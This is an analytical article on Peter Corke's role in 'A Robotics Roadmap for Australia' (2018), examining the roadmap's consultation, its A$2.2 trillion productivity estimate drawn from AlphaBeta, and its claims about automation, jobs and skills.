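# Peter Corke and "A Robotics Roadmap for Australia" (2018) on automation and jobs

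## How the roadmap was made and what Peter Corke contributed

*A Robotics Roadmap for Australia 2018* is a 212-page policy document about how Australia could use and build more robots. The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision, a university research centre based in Brisbane, launched it at Parliament House in Canberra on 18 June 2018. The roadmap argues, mostly on economic grounds, that Australia needs robots to keep its living standards, that robots will create more work than they destroy if displaced workers get help, and that government should fund, regulate and promote them. The roboticist Peter Corke directed the Centre at the time. Sue Keay, its chief operating officer, chaired the project and was the main author.

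### The Centre and its director

The Australian Research Council, the federal body that awards competitive research grants, gave the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision A$25.6 million over seven years, according to the Centre's *Annual Report 2018* (2021). Queensland University of Technology (QUT), the University of Adelaide, the Australian National University and Monash University shared the work. Partners included Oxford, Georgia Tech, several other overseas institutions, and Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency CSIRO.

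The Centre studied robotic vision, which means giving robots cameras and the software to interpret the images. A factory robot can weld car doors without seeing them because engineers make sure that every door arrives in the same place, but a robot that picks capsicums has to find each one. The Centre built a capsicum-picking robot, an underwater robot for the Great Barrier Reef, and Cartman, which picks up assorted goods and stows them in boxes. Cartman won the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge and a first prize of US$80,000, according to the Australian Research Council's *The future of robotics*.

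The Centre, which published the roadmap, had a stake in the subject. In *Disruption from Robots*, a set of slides about the roadmap, Keay said that robots remain rare in unstructured places because they cannot see, then went straight on to the Centre and its budget. The Centre's annual report openly cites the roadmap as an example of how "we lobby governments to work with our national robotic vision community". The roadmap is advocacy by people who build robots. That does not make it wrong, but its forecasts need checking with that in mind.

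Corke had spent most of his career on robots for mines, farms and the sea. He joined CSIRO in 1984, where his projects included automated draglines (the giant excavators of open-pit mines), driverless ore trucks for underground mines, and weed-spraying vehicles, according to QUT's *Distinguished Emeritus Professor Peter Corke*. He also founded and led CSIRO's Autonomous Systems Laboratory. He moved to QUT in January 2010. Two years later, when the research council invited bids for new centres, he and Robert Mahony of the Australian National University saw the chance for one that would combine robotics and computer vision. Corke directed the resulting centre from 2014 to 2020. He left full-time university service in January 2024 and is now an emeritus professor.

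Outside Australia, Corke is probably best known for teaching robotics through a textbook, free software and online lessons. He won the 2025 Joseph F. Engelberger Robotics Award for education (QUT, 2025). He researches how robots perceive and move, not labour markets, so a forecast about jobs that appears next to his name is outside his research field.

### A roadmap on the American model

A national technology roadmap describes what a country's researchers and firms can already do with a technology and what it could do for each industry in ten or fifteen years. It then recommends the changes that government and investors would need to make to get there, though these recommendations are not binding.

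Keay's team took their process from Henrik Christensen, a roboticist at the University of California, San Diego, who led the equivalent exercise in the United States. The American precedent was attractive because of the funding linked to it. Computerworld's *Robotics roadmap for Australia launches* credits the first US roadmap, published in 2009, with a US$70 million increase in research funding through the Obama administration's National Robotics Initiative. (The Australian roadmap gives a different figure for the initiative, US$100 million a year for five years.) Keay wrote in the Centre's annual report that national roadmaps had raised investment in robotics in the countries that produced them. Christensen also knew the Centre's work well. According to the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's *Director's Report* for 2017, he was the independent reviewer of its research that year and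 rated it very highly. Such a connection is unremarkable in a small field, but it does mean that the model came from inside the profession.

The project's scope widened over time. Science and Technology Australia, which passed on an early call for contributions to its members, described a roadmap "for robotic vision", the Centre's speciality. According to Keay, the first aim was to find out which Australian companies worked in robotics and computer vision and what they were worth to the economy. By publication, the subject had become robots of every kind, in every industry.

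"A Robotics Roadmap for Australia" defines robots as autonomous machines that can move within their physical environment and manipulate objects, with four features: mobility, interactivity, communication and autonomy. It then loosens this fairly strict definition in two ways. It acknowledges that some of the "robots" it describes lack one or more of the four features, and it uses "robotics" to cover all the neighbouring fields too, including computer vision, artificial intelligence, machine learning and automation in general. Under this second usage, a bank's software for processing forms counts as robotics. A reader who takes "robotics" to mean only physical machines will therefore misread many of the roadmap's numbers.

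To estimate the size of the industry, the Centre searched Orbis, a commercial database of companies, and found 1,177 Australian firms that "broadly cover robotics and/or computer vision". For 442 of them, public data pointed to almost 50,000 employees and more than A$12 billion in yearly revenue. As worded, these totals cover whole companies, including staff who may not work with robots. Later in 2018, the Centre's annual report gave the figure with fewer qualifications, as "more than 50,000" people at more than 1,100 companies. The change from "almost" to "more than" may well be fair, since the other 700 or so firms presumably have employees, but the roadmap gives no count for them. Official statistics could not settle the matter because the standard industrial classification for Australia and New Zealand had no adequate category for robotics, a gap the roadmap recommends filling.

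### The consultation

Between October 2017 and January 2018, the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision held workshops on six parts of the economy: resources, the built and natural environments, manufacturing, services, healthcare and defence. It also invited written submissions from companies and the public, according to its *Australia to get its first robotics roadmap*. In total, there were 92 participants, 37 submissions and 35 in-depth interviews. Three MBA students from the University of Queensland's business school supplied the interviews. Several parts of QUT, including its business school, funded the completion of the work.

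The Centre published percentages for who took part. Applied to the totals, they give these numbers of people:

| | Business | Research | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants (92) | 52%, or 48 people | 39%, or 36 | 9%, or 8 |
| Interviews (35) | 77.1%, or 27 | 8.6%, or 3 | 14.3%, or 5 |

The published figures have no separate category for workers or unions, so a union official could have attended and been counted in one of the three columns without being identifiable. The resources chapter drew on submissions and a workshop in Brisbane on 23 October 2017. It lists 21 contributors, including people from Woodside Energy, Barrick Gold, Caterpillar, CSIRO and two small robotics firms. No union is on the list, although the chapter predicts that greater automation will reduce or at least change mining jobs. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the reference list includes a draft report on Queensland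 manufacturing jobs prepared for the Australian Manufacturing Workers' Union, and one recommendation names unions among the bodies that a new government agency should work with.

A majority from business is reasonable for a document about technology in industry, but the roadmap also makes claims about what will happen to employees, and the people consulted were mainly those who sell, buy or study the machines. This balance seems to have affected the findings. Workshop participants, more than a third of them researchers, agreed that ethics needed immediate attention. The interviews, more than three-quarters of them with business, produced complaints about regulation and the difficulty of bringing a product to market. However, Keay also reports that participants kept raising the disruption that robots could cause, and that worry about existing employees lies behind several of the recommendations.

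The number of consultation meetings is uncertain. The roadmap lists six forums in five cities (Adelaide, Brisbane, Canberra, Melbourne and Sydney), but a later web page by the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision, *A Robotics Roadmap for Australia 2018*, gives five workshops. The later figure may be a count of cities rather than meetings, or it may leave out defence, which is missing from the workshop subjects on a third page, the Centre's *Robotics Roadmap for Australia*. The difference matters little. The Centre held a further session in December 2017 at the annual conference of the Australian Robotics and Automation Association, which would have added more roboticists.

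### What Corke did

According to the imprint page, Keay produced the roadmap as its chair, with "significant contributions" from David Fagan of QUT. She signed the executive summary. Corke, Elizabeth Croft of Monash and Marek Kowalkiewicz of QUT made up the editorial board, and Keay thanks them for editing sections of the text. She does not say which sections Corke edited.

Corke is missing from places where a principal author would normally appear. He was not one of the roadmap's 25 co-chairs, though his deputy Ian Reid and his co-founder Mahony were. Each chapter has its own list of contributors, and Corke is not on the lists for chapters 2 or 3. Keay, Fagan and the three MBA students are listed for chapter 2, on the state of the industry. For chapter 3, on jobs, skills, ethics and law, Keay and Fagan had help from the same students, a lawyer, a designer and a specialist in machine safety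 standards.

Keay also represented the project publicly. She announced the workshops, gave quotes to the trade press, and wrote the article that introduced the roadmap to roboticists abroad, Robohub's *A robotics roadmap for Australia* (2018). The roadmap was launched in June 2018. Corke was on sabbatical at the software company MathWorks in Boston from that month until September, and Reid ran the Centre in his absence. The roadmap has no foreword by Corke, and web searches turn up no launch speech or article by him about it.

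The Centre's annual reports do contain a few sentences about the roadmap. At the end of 2017 Corke, as director, promised that the Centre would complete and launch it the following year. In the 2018 director's report, he and Reid call the roadmap the Centre's first venture into national policy and say that Keay had "largely driven this work". They also write that it "forecasts robotics and automation will create, not replace jobs" and will add A$2.2 trillion to national productivity over 15 years. That is a blunter claim about jobs than the roadmap itself makes, since chapter 3 states that some jobs will disappear while new ones appear. This single clause in a report to a funding agency is the closest Corke comes on record to endorsing the roadmap's employment forecast.

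Corke was therefore responsible for the roadmap as the head of an institute is responsible for its publications, and he also did some of the editing. It would be a mistake to quote its forecasts as "Corke's predictions". The roadmap recommends regional clusters, in which robotics firms and researchers work near each other, and Corke acted on this idea by helping to form the Queensland Robotics Cluster and joining its advisory board.

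### The finished document

The roadmap rests on five principles, which read more like selling points. Robots should create meaningful jobs and, with the right policies, help to adapt existing ones ("jobs matter"). They should free workers from routine work ("time matters") and keep them out of danger. Investors need a clear picture of the industry before they commit money. Remote communities, which are expensive to reach in a country as large as Australia, should get better services.

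After the executive summary, the roadmap has two general chapters, one on the robotics industry and one on how robots will affect Australia. The next seven chapters cover sectors of the economy: resources, manufacturing, healthcare, services, defence, infrastructure, and a combined chapter on agriculture, the environment and space. Each describes current uses, future possibilities and some case studies. The case studies are vivid but rely on what companies report about themselves. For instance, one cites a Rio Tinto press release for the claim that each of the company's driverless ore trucks worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than a conventional truck, at roughly 15 per cent lower unit cost. The roadmap then has a chapter on the underlying technologies and an appendix that proposes public contests, such as one to run a dairy farm without people.

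The roadmap's executive summary lists its 18 recommendations under a heading that addresses them to government. Keay's team sorted them under five "imperatives". Three fall under industry, two under education, six under government, and seven under research and development or culture. Many are broad enough that few people would object, such as raising awareness of the benefits of robots. Others are specific, such as tax incentives for companies that develop technology in Australia, or microcredentials, which are short certified courses in a single skill.

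The roadmap depends on an argument about labour productivity, the value an economy produces per hour worked. If a bakery's staff work 100 hours and add A$5,000 of value to the flour and other inputs, their labour productivity is A$50 an hour. If a new oven lets them add A$6,000 in the same 100 hours, their productivity rises to A$60 an hour, though nobody has worked harder. Over the long run, rising productivity is the main way hourly pay can go up without somebody else's income going down.

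Keay writes in the executive summary that Australian labour productivity grew by 1.8 per cent a year over the five years to 2015–16, but that the country needs 2.5 per cent a year to maintain its standard of living. Compounded over 15 years, the lower rate would raise output per hour of work by about 31 per cent and the higher rate by about 45 per cent.

Keay's next step is muddled. She writes that the 2.5 per cent is "impossible to achieve through labour productivity alone" and that robots and automation can help to close the gap. But robots are one of the things that raise labour productivity, not an alternative to it. She puts the point better in her slides, where she says that labour productivity has been growing at 1.8 per cent and needs to grow at 2.5. "Maintain" is an odd word too, because output per hour is already growing. It makes sense if Keay means that living standards should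 keep rising at the pace Australians are used to, or if an ageing population leaves fewer people at work to support the rest, a reason the Centre gave later. On either reading, the claim is that Australia needs faster growth in output per hour and that automation could supply it. The roadmap relies on a single outside estimate, the A$2.2 trillion, for the size of that contribution.

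## Where the A$2.2 trillion figure comes from

The estimate comes from *The Automation Advantage*, a 2017 AlphaBeta study commissioned by Google. Google sells software that automates work, so it had an interest in an optimistic estimate. The roadmap's reference list names AlphaBeta but doesn't mention that Google funded the study. AlphaBeta published its method in detail, so it is possible to reconstruct the A$2.2 trillion figure and see what it measures.

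### The productivity gap

The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision used the estimate to argue that automation could help close the gap between Australia's productivity growth of 1.8 per cent and the 2.5 per cent that Keay said the country needed. For this part of the argument, she cited *Shifting the Dial* (2017), the first five-yearly review by the Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent economic adviser.

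Scott Morrison, then federal treasurer, also credited the 2.5 per cent to the commission. In a speech that CEDA (the Committee for Economic Development of Australia) wrote up, he said the country needed about that rate "to maintain the growth in our living standards". Keay left out "the growth in", which would explain her odd use of "maintain".

The 1.8 per cent was fairly good for Australia, whose 30-year average is 1.6 per cent according to the Productivity Commission's *Productivity and Income* (2017), a supporting paper to the review. The commission explains that Australia might need more than its average because falling export prices had cut income per person four years in a row and the population was ageing.

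Even so, 2.5 per cent is ambitious. A critic of the commission, writing in Inside Story, called the smaller goal of adding half a percentage point to growth "highly optimistic". The critic meant growth in output per unit of labour and equipment combined, and a country can raise output per hour without that by buying more equipment. But the roadmap's gap is larger, at 0.7 points.

The commission's paper cites some evidence specific to robots. The economists Graetz and Michaels studied 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 and found that robots raised growth, wages and productivity, though less skilled workers may have lost out. Keay's team instead relied on AlphaBeta, which studied automation of every kind.

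### From work tasks to hours saved

AlphaBeta set out to estimate how many hours of work machines take over. It had no ready-made record of how long Australians spend on each task, so it started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists more than 2,000 work activities across 964 American occupations, with a score for how often workers do each one. AlphaBeta converted the scores into weekly counts, with "several times a day" becoming 20 times a week and "hourly or more" becoming 40.

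The database records how often workers do each activity but not how long it takes. To estimate durations, the analysts assumed that everyone works 40 hours a week and that people in the same broad occupational group take equally long over the same activity. They then looked for durations that would make each occupation's activities add up to about 40 hours. With more than 2,000 unknowns and fewer than 964 equations, infinitely many sets of durations would fit. The analysts chose one using a standard technique that penalises large values, so the durations are plausible guesses rather than measurements.

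AlphaBeta claims that this approach "removes human error from the equation", which is a stretch. Its own staff chose the weekly counts. They also decided how to divide the activities among six groups, sometimes splitting one category 75–25 or 50–50 between two of them. Three groups count as hard to automate: dealing with people, creative work and decisions, and making sense of information. The other three count as automatable: processing information, predictable physical work and unpredictable physical work. (One of AlphaBeta's examples of a task that is hard to automate is writing a new computer program, which has dated badly.)

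Next, the analysts matched American occupations to Australian ones and applied official Australian figures for hours worked. They estimated that automatable tasks took up 40 per cent of the average working week in 2000 and 34 per cent in 2015. Extending the trend gives about 28 per cent in 2030. In a 35-hour week, that means two fewer hours of automatable work in 2030 than in 2015.

AlphaBeta presents this as a 15-year historical trend carried forward another 15 years. According to its appendix, though, the data cover only 2006 to 2014, and the figures for 2000, 2015 and 2030 are all extrapolated from them.

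A more basic problem is that AlphaBeta attributes the whole shift in tasks to machines, but the mix can change for other reasons. If a town with ten packers and ten carers hires ten more carers, packing falls from half of the town's work to a third without any new machines. Australia was closing its car factories and hiring more health workers during these years, so some of AlphaBeta's two hours probably has nothing to do with automation.

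### From hours to dollars

To convert hours into output, AlphaBeta used a short formula:

P = P₀ × (1 + vF) / (1 − F)

Here P₀ is output per hour at the start and P is output per hour afterwards. F is the share of working hours that machines take over, and v is the extra value of an hour spent on tasks that machines cannot do. AlphaBeta set v at 0.2 because hard-to-automate work pays about 20 per cent more per hour.

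In 2015 an average hour of Australian work produced A$84, so a 35-hour week produced A$2,940. If machines take over two of those hours, the worker produces the same A$2,940 in 33 hours, or about A$89 an hour. If the worker then spends the two free hours on work worth 20 per cent more, about A$107 an hour, the week's output rises to roughly A$3,154. That is A$90 an hour, an increase of 7 per cent, close to the 8 per cent that AlphaBeta reports.

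Most of this increase comes from the saved hours. The pay premium is a weak estimate, but it adds only about one percentage point. AlphaBeta's analysts derived the premium by comparing occupations, adjusting for age and hours but not for education. People who advise clients all day have usually had more schooling than people who pack boxes, so part of the difference in their pay probably reflects education, which a packer would not gain by saving two hours.

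The A$1.2 trillion, the larger part of the headline figure, comes from comparing two versions of Australia in 2030. Automation proceeds at its existing pace in both. In one, all the freed time goes into other work. In the other, none of it does, and people simply work less. AlphaBeta breaks down the change in GDP, the economy's total yearly output, as follows:

| A$ billion, 2015 prices | All freed time reused | None reused |
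|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2015 | 1,637 | 1,637 |
| Time that machines save | +160 | +160 |
| Change in hours worked per person | 0 | −160 |
| Growth of the workforce | +300 | +300 |
| Change in the value of the work people do | +30 | −60 |
| Other productivity growth | +450 | +450 |
| GDP in 2030 | 2,577 | 2,327 |

The two versions differ by A$250 billion in 2030. AlphaBeta added up the yearly differences from 2016 to 2030, discounted at 3 per cent a year, and got A$1.2 trillion. The arithmetic is sound, since assuming smooth growth to the end points in the table for both versions gives a similar total of about A$1.3 trillion.

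Both columns assume the same machines, so the A$1.2 trillion is the cost of leaving people idle, presented as a gain. Buying more robots would not produce any of it. At the existing pace, automation itself contributes the A$160 billion plus the A$30 billion in the first column, which makes GDP in 2030 about 8 per cent larger than it would otherwise be.

AlphaBeta's analysts do not expect the result in the second column. They write that history gives no reason to expect widespread and lasting unemployment from automation, and that the outcome will probably lie between the two extremes. If they are right, Australia would get part of the A$1.2 trillion whatever its government did, and better policy could add only the rest.

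The other A$1 trillion is the gain from automating faster. AlphaBeta assumed that Australian firms would catch up with American firms in automation by 2020 and stay level until 2030. Machines would then save the average worker more than four hours a week instead of two, everyone affected would stay employed, and productivity growth would rise from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent a year. When Keay launched the roadmap in June 2018, Australian firms had at most two and a half years left to catch up.

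AlphaBeta had no international count of automation, so it built a substitute from company accounts. It counted a listed firm as "engaging in automation" if the firm's investment and labour productivity had both grown by at least 5 per cent between 2010 and 2015. By this test, 9.1 per cent of listed firms in Australia were automating, compared with 20.3 per cent in the United States.

This is a poor test because it doesn't measure what the firm bought. It is also partly circular, since a firm must have rising productivity to count as an automator. It may also be unfair to Australia. The investment phase of the mining boom ended in 2012, so a mining company that had finished building its mines could fail the test while running dozens of driverless trucks. Germany also scores only 10.7 per cent, although its car factories are full of robots.

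AlphaBeta calls the combined A$2.2 trillion the maximum expected gain. It covers 15 years and averages about A$147 billion a year. For comparison, Australia's economy produced A$1.6 trillion in 2015. Nearly half of the gain, A$1 trillion, depends on people who had not yet joined the workforce in 2015.

### What changed on the way into the roadmap

The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision was fairly careful with the headline figure. Keay writes "up to" A$2.2 trillion, and chapter 3 states both conditions, that firms must automate faster and that displaced workers must find other work. But she also attributes the whole amount to "robot-driven productivity gains", while AlphaBeta's definition of automation includes combine harvesters and spell checkers. The roadmap uses "robotics" loosely, but the term probably does not include spell checkers even there, and AlphaBeta gives no separate figure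 for robots.

The two growth rates are also inconsistent. According to chapter 3, matching international peers could raise productivity growth by more than 50 per cent. A 50 per cent increase on the roadmap's own 1.8 per cent gives 2.7 per cent, above the 2.5 per cent that Australia supposedly needs. But AlphaBeta started from 1.4 per cent, and its fastest scenario reaches only 2.2 per cent. AlphaBeta's numbers are consistent with Keay's claim that robots can narrow the gap, but they don't support the stronger claim in chapter 3 that robotics is among the technologies that "can deliver the required productivity gains".

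Several smaller figures also changed meaning or lost their context:

- Keay writes that wages for non-automatable work "will be 20% higher". AlphaBeta's 20 per cent is the existing pay difference between two kinds of task. Its actual wage forecast is that low-skilled workers could earn 10 per cent more by 2030, about A$6,000 a year, if they learn new tasks and firms automate faster.
- Keay repeats AlphaBeta's finding that 62 per cent of low-skilled workers will be more satisfied with their jobs. The 62 per cent includes anyone whose predicted satisfaction rises at all. On a ten-point scale, the least satisfying kinds of task score 7.4 and the most satisfying 7.8.
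- The claim that "50% fewer" Australian firms automate than in leading countries is AlphaBeta's own mistake, which Keay copied. The leading countries average 13.9 per cent against Australia's 9.1. They have about 50 per cent more such firms, so Australia has about a third fewer.

The oddest claim is that automation in manufacturing could increase employment by 6 per cent by 2025. Keay credits this forecast to AlphaBeta, but it does not appear in the AlphaBeta study. It may come from a 2015 Boston Consulting Group study of German industry, though this is a guess. If so, Keay's team applied a forecast for Germany, which makes and exports industrial machinery, to Australia, which had just lost its car industry.

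### Using robots and making them

The Australian Centre for Robotic Vision took its data on actual robots from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Australia had 83 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, which put it 18th in the world. South Korea, in first place, had 631. Chapter 3 gives Australia 84 robots per 10,000 "people", which would mean more than 200,000 industrial robots nationwide, when the country had about 7,500.

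The world average was 74, so Australia was slightly above it, which is hard to reconcile with Keay's remark that "as a nation we apply robots very little". The trend supports her remark better. The number of industrial robots in Australia grew by 1 per cent between 2011 and 2016, while the world total grew by 56 per cent. Australia's growth was slow partly because car making, which uses robots heavily, declined. The ranking also leaves out mining, where the roadmap's contributors regard Australia as a world leader in automation.

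The size of the local robotics industry is harder to measure. The 442 firms for which the Centre had data would average 113 employees and A$27 million in revenue each. The roadmap also cites PitchBook, a database of private investment, which listed nine Australian robotics and drone companies that had tried to raise capital since 2008. These averaged only 11 employees and had raised A$6.5 million between them. The 442 are probably mostly established engineering firms that do some robotics, so their total of almost 50,000 staff is a doubtful measure of robotics employment. Even if they all worked in robotics, they would make up only about 0.4 per cent of Australia's workforce.

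The A$2.2 trillion does not depend on who makes the machines. A dairy farm that imports a milking robot saves as many hours as one that buys an Australian model. Yet Keay opens her economic case by saying that Australia must develop "a vibrant robotics industry" to maintain its standard of living. She connects the industry to the gains from automation by saying that firms wanting robots often cannot find anyone to choose, install and adapt them. That is a sensible argument for training and supporting local installers, but AlphaBeta's total does not measure what such an industry would be worth.

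### The forecast against the record

AlphaBeta expected output per hour to rise from A$84 in 2015 to A$103 in 2030 if past trends continued, not counting any gains from catching up with the United States. That is growth of about 1.4 per cent a year, which was a modest forecast in 2017.

Labour productivity growth was already falling short when the roadmap came out in June 2018. In the financial year that ended that month, labour productivity grew by 0.2 per cent across the whole economy, according to SBS's *Productivity growth continues to ease*. It grew by 0.4 per cent in the market sector, which leaves out industries where output is hard to measure, according to the Productivity Commission's *Productivity Bulletin 2019* (2019).

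Productivity growth has not recovered. The commission put it at under 0.3 per cent a year since 2015 in its March 2026 bulletin, as reported in Capital Brief's *Productivity back to where it was two years ago* (2026). Manufacturing improved faster than any other sector over the latest year, at 1.7 per cent, but this was still well below the roadmap's 2.5 per cent.

Growing at 0.3 per cent a year, output per hour would have reached less than A$87 by 2025, in 2015 prices, compared with the roughly A$96 required by AlphaBeta's trend. Reaching A$103 by 2030 would now take growth of around 3.5 per cent a year. The rate was 2.2 per cent from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, a period the commission calls a golden age.

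AlphaBeta attributed A$7 of its expected A$19 increase to automation, so by 2025 automation alone should have added more than A$4.50 an hour. The actual increase from all causes was less than A$3. Automation may still have helped while other factors reduced productivity. The commission partly blamed the weak result of 2017–18 on low investment in equipment, which fits Keay's complaint that Australian firms are slow to buy machines. But the A$2.2 trillion figure depended on faster automation adding to the old trend, and that trend did not continue.

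## What the roadmap and Corke said about jobs and skills

The weak productivity figures matter for jobs too because, according to the roadmap, new work will come from productivity gains. In chapter 3, Keay's team expect job losses early, mainly in services, and larger job gains later.

### How a machine could create jobs

The argument uses two terms from economics. The substitution effect is the work that disappears when a machine takes over tasks, and the income effect is the work that appears because the machine has made somebody richer. Suppose a warehouse employs 100 packers and buys machines that do the work of 40. The substitution effect is 40 lost jobs. But the warehouse's costs have fallen, so its customers pay less, its owners earn more or the other 60 packers get a raise. Whoever gains spends the extra money on things like restaurant meals or new kitchens, and the restaurants and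 builders hire staff. If they hire more than 40 people, total employment rises.

They may well hire fewer. The owners might save the money or spend it overseas, and part of the gain goes to the machines' maker, which in Australia is usually a foreign company. Even if 50 new jobs appear, a packer aged 58 may be unable to fit kitchens. Economists therefore have to measure or model the size of the income effect, because theory alone doesn't determine it.

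Keay's team write that in the long run income effects are likely to "comfortably outweigh" substitution effects, but they give no model, number or citation to support this. They also don't say how long the long run is. The only indication in chapter 3 is that conditions for the working class got worse for several decades after the first industrial revolution, until governments brought in reforms. Over a period that long, a packer laid off at 45 would reach retirement age.

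Almost the same sentence appears in Synergies Economic Consulting's *The robotics and automation advantage for Queensland* (2018), which QUT commissioned and which came out in the same month as the roadmap. That version defines the medium term as three to five years and the long run as six years or more. It's unclear who wrote the sentence first, but the two documents don't corroborate each other, because both came from QUT and the wording is nearly identical.

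Chapter 3 leaves out a better argument from AlphaBeta, the roadmap's main economic source. AlphaBeta estimated that 71 per cent of the shift away from automatable work would happen inside existing jobs, as when a shop assistant scans fewer items and helps more customers. Only 35 minutes of the two hours that machines were expected to save each week would come from people changing jobs. In a 35-hour week that is 1.7 per cent of all work, or very roughly 200,000 of Australia's 12 million jobs, spread over 15 years. AlphaBeta also pointed to American farms, where tractors and combine harvesters replaced labourers in the 1950s and 1960s while national unemployment fell from 6.8 per cent in 1958 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. The example shows that an economy can absorb a large loss of jobs in one industry, but later technologies may not leave people as much other work to move into.

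### The bank, the chief executives and the mines

Chapter 3's main example of job losses is National Australia Bank, which had recently announced 6,000 job cuts. Keay's team attribute the cuts to artificial intelligence. They add that the bank planned to hire 2,000 people with technology skills, and conclude that the net change is what matters. The net change here is a loss of 4,000 jobs. The example illustrates only substitution. A single company is a poor place to look for an income effect, since most of the new jobs would be elsewhere.

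Synergies Economic Consulting gives a more encouraging example from banking. The United States had 60,000 cash machines and 485,000 bank tellers in 1985. By 2002 it had 352,000 cash machines and 527,000 tellers, because banks had opened more branches and offered more services. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 600,500 tellers in 2008 and expected 638,000 by 2018, but its later counts put the number below 500,000 by then, as customers moved to online banking. Tellers benefited from automation for about twenty years before their numbers fell, so the example is encouraging only if it ends before the decline.

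The roadmap's executive summary also calls it "sobering" that 58 per cent of chief executives were considering automation as a way to reduce headcount, and credits the figure to the accounting firm PwC. Chapter 3 instead states that most chief executives who consider adopting the technology do so to reduce headcount. There may also be a copying error, because the summary cites the same PwC page for the finding that 58 per cent of consumers expect robotics to be good for society, though the matching percentages could be a coincidence. The figure for chief executives measures their intentions, not how many jobs were lost.

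The roadmap's resources chapter warns that automation may reduce jobs and quotes a government projection that mining employment would fall by 14.1 per cent in the five years to November 2020. The projection dates from 2016, when the mining boom was winding down, so automation was at most part of the reason for the projected fall. Official figures show that mining employment rose over those five years, while driverless trucks were becoming more common.

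### Two forecasts with one citation

To describe the wider danger, Keay's team cited the best-known figure in the field, from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47 per cent of jobs in the United States were at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne considered whether machines could do the work of 702 occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not predict how many people would lose their jobs, which also depends on wages, the cost of the machines and what customers will accept.

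The roadmap applies the 47 per cent to "North American and British jobs", but Frey and Osborne's paper covers neither Canada nor Britain, and the usual British figure was much lower. Wright (2017) gives 47 per cent for the US and up to 35 per cent for the UK in *In just 20 years a robot could steal your job*, an article for the British site The Canary, and credits both figures to Bank of America Merrill Lynch.

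Keay's team then report "more recent" work by Frey and Osborne, in which about 20 per cent of jobs were vulnerable over the next decade, 10 per cent would grow and the outlook for the other 70 per cent was impossible to predict. They cite the same paper for these figures as for the 47 per cent, but the figures probably come from *The Future of Skills* (2017), a study published by the British innovation charity Nesta and the education company Pearson. Osborne co-wrote that study, but Frey did not.

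The mistake wrongly suggests that two researchers reconsidered their estimate and cut it by more than half. The 20 per cent is not a corrected version of the 47 per cent, because the Nesta and Pearson study addressed a different question. It forecast which occupations would grow or shrink by 2030 for any reason, including ageing and trade. If the fate of 70 per cent of jobs really is impossible to predict, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the gains will be comfortable.

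### 725,810 jobs for Queensland

Synergies Economic Consulting did attempt the calculation that the roadmap lacks, though only for Queensland. It concluded that ten years of rapid automation would "very likely" bring 725,810 jobs. The study has three scenarios:

| Over ten years | Conservative | Very likely | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct addition to yearly growth | 1 point | 1.5 points | 2 points |
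| Indirect addition | none | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| New jobs | 978,000 | 1,118,780 | 1,463,420 |
| Jobs displaced | 485,950 | 392,970 | 297,590 |
| Net gain | 492,950 | 725,810 | 1,165,830 |

(The conservative column is out by 900 in the original.)

The consultants first assumed how much automation would add to the state's economic growth. They converted that growth into jobs using employment multipliers, the ratios of further jobs supported to each new job. They then subtracted the jobs that machines would displace, using industry estimates from the McKinsey Global Institute. The extra growth, the most important number in the model, was an assumption, so the result is not evidence that automation raises growth.

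The consultants chose the extra growth after reviewing other studies, and they misread at least one of them. They write that AlphaBeta forecast a 51 per cent rise in labour productivity, equal to economic growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year. AlphaBeta actually forecast a 51 per cent rise in the *rate* of productivity growth, from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent a year. That increase of 0.8 percentage points is less than Synergies assumed even in its conservative scenario.

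The totals don't quite match the stated method either. The consultants say they started from underlying growth of 3 per cent. At that rate, with the additions in the middle column, an economy of A$298 billion would grow by about A$183 billion in ten years. Their table gives A$148 billion, which fits underlying growth of a little over 2 per cent.

The headline figure of 725,810 extra jobs is also larger than the effect of automation. Queensland had gained about 240,000 jobs over the previous ten years without any special push, and Synergies' own comparison puts the new figure 485,000 above that. Even the difference is very large. The state had about 2.4 million people in work, so 725,810 more would be a 30 per cent rise in a decade. Fewer than 200,000 Queenslanders were unemployed, so most of the new workers would have to come from migration or population growth.

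In this model, faster automation displaces fewer people. The consultants call this result "apparently counter-intuitive" and explain that a richer economy can alter jobs instead of abolishing them. That could happen, but the study offers little evidence for it, and the result suits the interests of a university that builds robots. The consultants concede that formal modelling would be very difficult and that they can't say which industries or occupations would get the jobs.

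Their historical evidence is more useful. Between 1999 and 2017 Queensland employment rose by about half, although farming and wholesale trade shrank. Population growth would explain much of that rise, but unemployment also fell, from 7.7 per cent in 1999 to 6.2 per cent in 2017–18. This suggests that, across the state as a whole, people who lost jobs in declining industries found other work.

### Inequality and the skills remedies

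Keay's team worry that the owners of robots could capture the gains from automation at the expense of workers. They note the decline of unions and the growth of casual work, but take some comfort from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, which had been largely stable in Australia this century. Synergies Economic Consulting is more pessimistic, reporting that labour's share of Queensland's income fell from 61 to 58.1 per cent in a single year and that recent technological change had generally increased inequality. A one-year fall is weak evidence, especially in a mining state, where profits vary with export prices. Still, labour's share is a closer measure of what worried Keay's team than the Gini coefficient is.

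They mention a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, as a possible way to ease the transition. They don't recommend it. Their remedies are mostly about skills:

- Universities and vocational colleges should offer microcredentials, and undergraduate degrees should include them.
- Government should fund retraining, with particular attention to people already in the workforce.
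- The robotics industry should recruit more women. Women made up 15.4 per cent of engineering graduates and 12.4 per cent of practising engineers, and neither figure had moved for more than a decade.
- Government should make it easier to bring in skilled migrants, since visa restrictions were putting talented people off.

This list mixes two problems. Robotics firms were short of engineers, and some workers were about to lose their jobs. More women in engineering and more skilled migration would help with the shortage, but neither would do much for a redundant bank teller. Retraining would help, but the roadmap includes no budget for it and no estimate of how many people would need it. Keay's team admit that age and limited schooling may stop some workers from moving into technical jobs, and a short certified course seems an inadequate response to that.

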